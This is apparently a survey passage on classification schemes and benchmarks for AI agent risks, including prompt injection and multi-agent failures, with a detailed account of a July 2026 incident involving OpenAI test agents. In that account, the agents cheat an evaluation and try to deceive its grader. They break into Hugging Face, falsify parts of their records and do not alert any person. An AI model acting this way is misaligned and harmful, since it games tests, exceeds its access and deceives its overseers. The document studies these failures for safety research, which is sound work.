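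The registry sorts its records into 12 "surfaces", which are kinds or parts of systems, such as browser agents and memory stores. InjecAgent's cases fall under three of them: 434 resemble work for an enterprise assistant, 434 for a browser agent and 186 for a coding agent. These figures mostly reflect the choice of tools, since each tool has 62 cases and the three surfaces have seven, seven and three tools respectively.

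Even the number of surfaces depends on the mapping rule. All 1,054 cases run in the same generic test program, so a literal mapping would put them all under "agent framework". The registry's team instead classified each tool by the deployed product it resembles. This is more useful to someone choosing a benchmark but requires more judgment.

The finding about triggers is much firmer. Every InjecAgent case needs an attacker, but 92 failures in the registry had none. They include destructive shell commands and posts that nobody asked the agent to publish. To test for such failures, the registry's team suggests varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the options for recovery, without adding malicious content. For the deleted folder, a tester could keep the ordinary request to free some space but fill the disk, make the largest folder a shared one, let the agent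 delete without confirmation and remove the backup.

InjecAgent is especially open to this criticism because it was designed to study injection. Finding out whether other benchmarks have the same gap would require a wider survey.

### Forty benchmarks and ten risks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. They used ten risk categories drawn from earlier surveys instead of OWASP's list. They classify a benchmark's coverage of a risk as primary if testing for that risk is an explicit aim, and secondary if some test cases touch on it.

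| Risk | What goes wrong | Benchmarks with primary coverage |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Direct misuse | The agent carries out a user's harmful request | 4 |
| R2 Indirect prompt injection | Instructions hidden in data take over the agent | 5 |
| R3 Tool misuse | The agent turns a reasonable plan into a damaging action | 5 |
| R4 Goal misalignment | The agent meets its target by breaking unstated rules | 4 |
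| R5 Multi-agent risks | Agents collude, leak information or spread errors | 9 |
| R6 Memory and state | Stored information becomes corrupt or disappears | 7 |
| R7 Environment and ecosystem | Actions cause physical, financial or legal damage, or a supplier's component is malicious | 3 |
| R8 Autonomy and control | The agent evades oversight or resists shutdown | 6 |
| R9 Privacy | The agent exposes sensitive data | 6 |
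| R10 Robustness | The agent acts on invented information or behaves inconsistently | 0 |

The counts add up to 49 because some benchmarks have more than one primary risk. One researcher made the initial assignments, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells, but Li, Fung and colleagues rightly don't present this as independent agreement, since the models could see the existing labels.

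Robustness is the clearest gap. Seven benchmarks partly cover it, but none is designed to test whether an agent behaves the same way when a user rewords a request, or whether an early mistake grows over a long task. These problems can occur without an attacker and may be among the most common in ordinary use.

Categories with many benchmarks can also have gaps. All six memory benchmarks test attacks, such as planting false information. None tests what happens when an agent loses a safety instruction while summarizing a long conversation to save space. Li, Fung and colleagues cite the OpenClaw agent that deleted a Meta director's emails as a real example of this failure. Multi-agent risks have the most benchmarks, but all nine run in isolated environments with a limited set of tools. The three benchmarks for environmental risks all involve robots or similar agents in simulated homes, so they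 are of little use for assessing an agent that runs up a cloud bill.

The survey also shows that many benchmarks, but far from all, depend on an attacker as InjecAgent does. Of the 40 benchmarks, 13 test agents with malicious content in the environment, four with harmful requests from users, and nine with interactions between agents. In the remaining 14, the risk comes from the task itself or from the agent's own tendencies. Not all 14 resemble ordinary use, since some ask a household robot to do something dangerous.

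OpenAgentSafety comes closer. It gives agents 356 tasks with real tools, including a shell and a browser. According to Li, Fung and colleagues, agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the tasks with a safety risk, even when the user's prompt was harmless. A researcher who looked only at attack benchmarks would miss these failures.

### Why one test is not coverage

King and colleagues count a category as represented if a benchmark includes a test for it, and acknowledge that this doesn't mean the benchmark covers every variant of an attack. This limit matters because small changes to a test can greatly change its result. In InjecAgent, GPT-4 followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases with the basic wording and 47% with a more forceful one. Li, Fung and colleagues describe a scheming benchmark in which removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. An audit would count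 the category as represented with either version of that benchmark, even though a 59% rate suggests a serious problem and a 3% rate a minor one.

Two benchmarks in the same category may disagree even more. Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks, including InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which both test prompt injection. In their results, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed none of the sampled injections in InjecAgent and all of those in AgentDojo.

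The 100% attack success rate reported for three models on AgentDojo needs checking before anyone relies on it. The researchers calculated attack success as one minus a security score. If that score already recorded successful attacks, the true rate would be 0%. They argue that the result is genuine because models behave consistently across AgentDojo's different settings, but reversed scores would be just as consistent. This matters for their main conclusion, that the four benchmarks rank models no more consistently than chance. If the AgentDojo scores are reversed, correcting them would make Grok 4.20 the least safe model on three of the four benchmarks.

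A benchmark's metrics also limit what we can conclude from a filled cell. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure safety but not whether the agent does useful work, so an agent that refused every request could get an excellent score. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on agents and related engineering, ten of them benchmarks. It found that benchmarks focus more on successful attacks and lost task performance than on excessive permissions, withdrawing an agent's access or recovering from damage. A test that scored only the agent's decision would have left out the missing delay in the PocketOS case.

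### How a full table can miss ordinary failures

If a company wrote one attack for each category from ASI01 to ASI10, its audit table would have no empty cells, but none of its tests would involve an honest user making an ordinary request. The deleted-folder case would remain untested, even under the registry's broad version of ASI02, because the attack on that category would already have filled the cell.

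ACE is an example of this. King and colleagues exclude T5, in which invented information spreads through a system, as "Reliability, not security". They also label a session benign whenever nobody planted an attack in it. If the agent had deleted the wrong folder in one of ACE's more than 1,200 benign sessions, it would still be labeled benign, and a detector that raised an alarm would lose points. That is sensible for a study of attack detection, but a company couldn't rely on a detector that scores well on ACE to prevent accidents.

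A simple remedy is to give every category two cells, one for tests with an attacker and one for tests without. In our mapping, ACE would then have five represented and three partial cells out of 20, and all ten cells for tests without an attacker would be empty. Some combinations make little sense, such as ASI01 without an attacker, which is hard to imagine, so an auditor should mark those as not applicable.

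### When one category is enough

A benchmark with empty cells can still be useful. InjecAgent would fill only ASI01 and ASI02 under the registry's rules, but its 1,054 cases let researchers compare many tools and attacks. AgentDojo also concentrates on injection, with 629 security cases and 97 ordinary tasks, and it checks the state of the simulated email or bank account afterward. It can therefore show whether a defense that stops attacks also makes the agent less useful, which ten shallow tests spread across the Top 10 could not do.

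Some categories also need quite different test setups. A test of messages between agents needs several agents, while a test of misplaced trust needs people or a convincing substitute for them. Covering every category in one benchmark would probably make each part worse.

Breadth matters more for the set of benchmarks a company uses before releasing a product than for any single benchmark. Li, Fung and colleagues propose a common set of eight to ten benchmarks that would span all their risk categories. Auditing that set could reveal a real gap in coverage, while an audit of InjecAgent alone mostly confirms the scope its designers intended.

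### Auditing OWASP's own guidance

Researchers have also audited OWASP's own work for gaps. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's agentic guidance had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. MITRE ATLAS reached 52.8%, and the lowest-scoring framework reached 6.2%.

A language model proposed most of the threats. The researchers described modern agent systems in 86 chapters and asked the model to look for threats in each component, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One certified professional did the initial review, revising or removing candidates that were redundant, mistaken or out of scope. The final comparison uses 193 main items in nine groups.

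Each framework got a score from 1 to 3 on every item. A 1 means minimal guidance, a 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and a 3 means a direct and specific remedy. Nguyen and colleagues count a 2 as covered, and most of OWASP's total depends on that decision. The 65.3% corresponds to 126 items, of which only 28 (14.5% of the 193) received a 3. OWASP would still come first if only direct remedies counted, but nobody would describe 14.5% as good coverage. (The abstract states that no framework covers most of any category, which can't be true of a framework that covers 65.3% of all the items.)

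OWASP leads two other frameworks, which both scored 62.2%, by only six items, and the researchers report no measure of agreement between scorers. OWASP's score also covers five of its documents, including the threat guide and advice on security controls, so it doesn't measure ASI01 to ASI10 alone.

The total implicitly weights each group by its number of items. Unpredictable behavior has 34 items and injection has seven, so unpredictable behavior counts nearly five times as much. OWASP scores well on injection, so dividing injection into more items would probably have raised OWASP's percentage. Five items were not covered by any framework. Three of them concern two specialized planning methods, and another is a residual category for "other" trust risks, which no framework could easily address.

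The list is also biased toward attacks, because the prompts told the model to reason like an adversary. They required it to explain how each threat differs from those already documented for single models without memory. A mistake by an agent working alone, such as misreading a request and deleting a folder, was therefore unlikely to be listed, so the 65.3% gives almost no information about whether OWASP's guidance covers such failures.

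## Multi-agent risks and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the categories discussed so far classify what one agent did. But some failures arise only when agents interact, and each agent's part can look harmless on its own. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models. The main classification schemes predate the break-in, so it is a good test of whether they are complete.

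### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) excludes risks that would arise in much the same way with a single system. It sorts the remaining failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. In one experiment, two language models chose actions for vehicles that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. The researchers had trained one model to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed its own rule, so a coder who examined either one alone would find nothing wrong. The researchers built the clash into the training, so the result shows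 only that such failures can happen. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating.

Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. This definition includes both wars and overfishing. In a test called GovSim, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases.

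Collusion is unwanted cooperation. German gas stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. Profit margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in markets without a monopoly. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the software learned to collude. The evidence is indirect, though, and pricing software is much simpler than today's agents.

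They also list seven factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that others don't, and may mislead them |
| Network effects | A small change, such as a false claim, spreads from agent to agent |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favors agents that behave badly |
| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents react to each other in a feedback loop |
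| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't back out of dangerous ones |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new ways to attack and new weaknesses |

In a harmless feedback loop in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until a biology textbook was listed at $24 million.

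Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the factors overlap and that there may be others. They take their three failure modes from game theory and add examples, so their list comes from expert enumeration rather than incident data.

### Where MIT and OWASP put these risks

Subdomain 7.6 of MIT's repository covers multi-agent risks and belongs to the domain for system safety, failures and limitations. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes it as containing the same three failure modes and the same seven factors.

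OWASP's agentic Top 10 has two relevant entries, ASI07 for insecure messages between agents and ASI08 for cascading failures. Both describe problems that pass from one agent to another, so neither clearly covers collusion, in which all the agents may be working normally and sending genuine messages. The driving experiment is also hard to classify, since no fault spread from one model to the other.

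A more basic problem is that recording one agent's actions can miss harm that comes from agents interacting. In the gas station case, each program's record would show only that it had set a price. Li and colleagues, in their survey of agent benchmarks, similarly argue that tests of single agents can't predict what happens when agents interact.

People who supervise agents face the same difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues describe an approval screen that shows one agent's general intention but doesn't show that, as a result, a second agent will call a payment service, a third will change financial databases, and a fourth will send notifications. The reviewer approves a reasonable request without seeing all the actions that will follow.

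### What happened in July 2026

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and meant each to work alone. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken in the required way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal system. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board.

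Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained each answer, so they spent days trying to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of this wider effort to cheat. Many agents were looking for information about the grader in Hugging Face's systems. About 700 joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours. They reached private database records and code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

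According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week after it happened.

### How the agents behaved as a group

The agents divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed rules for claiming a job, putting it on hold and vetoing a plan.

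These rules sometimes failed. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another accidentally posed as a different agent and set off an unwanted action. After that, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

Agents also pressed others to run experiments that might help the other agents but would probably ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. One agent that agreed had written, "We should obey collective."

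Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 as trying to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers didn't check the labels in detail.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Agents also occasionally restrained one another. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

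No agent in the transcripts alerted a person, and a search found only three to six that considered it. Agents tried much more often to change the record of what they had done. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain false entries that agents created, although the ones the researchers found were small, obvious tests.

It's less clear how much the agents gained by cooperating. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that similar agents probably couldn't have reached alone. This is convincing for experiments whose results arrived only after an agent's own run had ended, because only other agents could use those results. But the researchers didn't compare the group with agents working alone, and the group never found a general way to deceive the grader during the period studied.

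Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that several agents might work together to overcome their safeguards. They also discussed agents that hide messages inside innocent-looking text. In one experiment, GPT-4 did this undetected 26% of the time. OpenAI's agents mostly didn't disguise their messages this way, and many were in abbreviated but readable English.

### Limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and nearly all their evidence came from July 7 to July 13. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. They couldn't question the main model.

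The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because many were millions of tokens long. That model accounted for roughly 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The figures for motives are therefore less reliable than the number of messages.

Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong forum post about the findings, criticized the narrow scope and OpenAI's power to redact. One reader also worried that misaligned coordination might not be obvious from any single transcript. This would be a problem for classification as well as monitoring, because researchers usually code one trace at a time.

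### Testing four schemes on the event

A new incident can show where a scheme has gaps, but only if coders don't adjust the definitions to fit it. We suggest this procedure:

1. Choose a version of the scheme from before the event, and keep its definitions fixed.
2. Split the event into elements before looking at the categories. Each element should be something that could have happened without the others.
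3. Find the closest category for each element. It "fits" if the definition covers the element as written, and is "stretched" if the coder has to ignore or reinterpret part of the definition. An element is "residual" if only an "other" category can hold it, and "missing" if nothing can.
4. For every stretched fit, write down which part of the definition caused the problem.
5. Have a second person repeat the coding without seeing the first person's marks.

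We applied the first four steps to ASI01 through ASI10, MITRE ATLAS, MAST and MIT's domains. We did the coding below ourselves, and nobody has repeated it. We used the short definitions from earlier sections and coded ATLAS mostly by tactic, so someone working from the full catalogue might find closer matches.

| Element | ASI01 to ASI10 | MITRE ATLAS | MAST | MIT domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents open a channel and pool their work | Stretched: ASI10 | Missing | Missing | Fits: multi-agent risks |
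| A mistaken belief about the grader guides the group | Fits: ASI08 | Missing | Stretched: failing to ask for clarification | Fits: multi-agent risks |
| Agents press others to sacrifice their own tasks | Stretched: ASI01 | Stretched: indirect prompt injection | Fits: task derailment | Fits: multi-agent risks |
| An agent accidentally poses as another and triggers an action | Fits: ASI07 | Missing | Missing | Fits: multi-agent risks |
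| Agents break into an outside company | Fits: ASI10 | Stretched: gaining access, stealing data | Stretched: disobeying the task specification | Fits: AI pursuing its own goals |
| Agents falsify parts of their records | Fits: ASI10 | Stretched: avoiding detection | Missing | Fits: AI pursuing its own goals |
| No agent alerts a person | Missing | Missing | Stretched: withholding information | Stretched: multi-agent risks |

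None of the four schemes has an "other" category for these elements, so a coder who doesn't want to leave a cell empty has a strong incentive to stretch a definition.

Splitting the break-in into five steps instead of one would change every total, and some of the marks are debatable, so the number of fits shouldn't be read as a score. For example, ASI08 fits if the mistaken belief about the grader spread through messages, and one agent did pass it to another that way. But several agents may have read the same paper and made the same mistake separately, in which case ASI08 would fit poorly. Hammond and colleagues include such correlated failures under network effects.

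ATLAS does not fit this event cleanly, even though the event, unlike the Replit deletion, was an attack. Its tactics all assume an adversary, and the only candidate here is a group of agents that OpenAI had started for a test. Treating these agents as an adversary is easier to defend than in Replit's case, since many of them recognized that they were doing something unauthorized. But the resulting record would look like an ordinary attack by outsiders and would omit the most unusual fact about the event, which is that the attackers were OpenAI's own test agents.

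MAST has failure modes for agents that withhold information or ignore each other, both cases of too little cooperation. OpenAI's agents cooperated when they shouldn't have. MAST's traces came from systems whose designers wanted the agents to work together, so unwanted cooperation was unlikely to appear in them.

MIT's scheme fits best, but it puts all seven elements into just two subdomains. Five fall under multi-agent risks, including a mistaken belief and an accidental impersonation, which have little in common. A reader who saw only the category code would know only that agents had interacted and something had gone wrong.

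### When a stretched fit should become a new category

When an incident fits a category only loosely, a small change to the category's wording is sometimes enough. ASI01 covers only attackers redirecting agents, but in July messages from other agents also redirected them. OWASP could cover this by replacing "attackers" with "attackers or other agents", and the usual advice to treat incoming text with suspicion would still apply.

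The case for a new category is stronger when an existing category's poor fit also makes the right remedy harder to see. ASI10's comparison with a disloyal employee suggests restricting or shutting down the agent responsible, but that would have done little about a message board with 1,200 users. OpenAI instead needed to separate the agents properly and look for patterns across their transcripts.

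A problem should also be likely to recur before it gets its own category, since a list with a category for every strange event would be useless. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's models had been creating improvised message boards since at least May. OpenAI erased one on July 6, and agents were communicating again by July 8. Agents from other companies have done something similar. We think this is enough to justify a category for unsanctioned cooperation between agents, and the scale of the damage in July strengthens the case.

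We are less sure about the failure to alert a person. Some agents saw no way to report what they had found, and others raised their concerns on the message board instead. Silence is easier to classify as a failure if the developer has given agents a reporting channel and told them when to use it. A tester could then check whether the agents use it as instructed.

### Can "rogue agents" absorb everything?

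One could argue that ASI10 in OWASP's list already covers unsanctioned cooperation, because agents that secretly work together are rogue agents. This is hard to refute because the category is broad enough to include almost anything an agent shouldn't do. Under the wider rule for ASI10 in *The Agent Incident Registry*, most or all of the seven elements would fit, and OWASP's list would seem almost complete even though it contains nothing about cooperation.

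ASI10 may be too broad a category, because it would contain both the break-in at Hugging Face and Replit's deleted database. Tighter permissions might have saved the database, but they wouldn't have revealed that hundreds of agents were coordinating in the break-in. A company could also fill the ASI10 row in its coverage audit with a test of one agent and never find out what its agents do when they can communicate.

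Broad categories are still useful because someone reporting a new kind of incident needs somewhere to put it immediately. A category such as "agents that use a message board to cheat on a test" would be too narrow, because it fits only this event. A reasonable compromise is to keep ASI10 and add two required fields to every incident record, one for how many agents took part and one for whether anyone meant them to interact. For the break-in, the entries would be "about 700" and "no". Researchers could then find similar cases and move them to a new category later without rereading every incident filed under "rogue agents".
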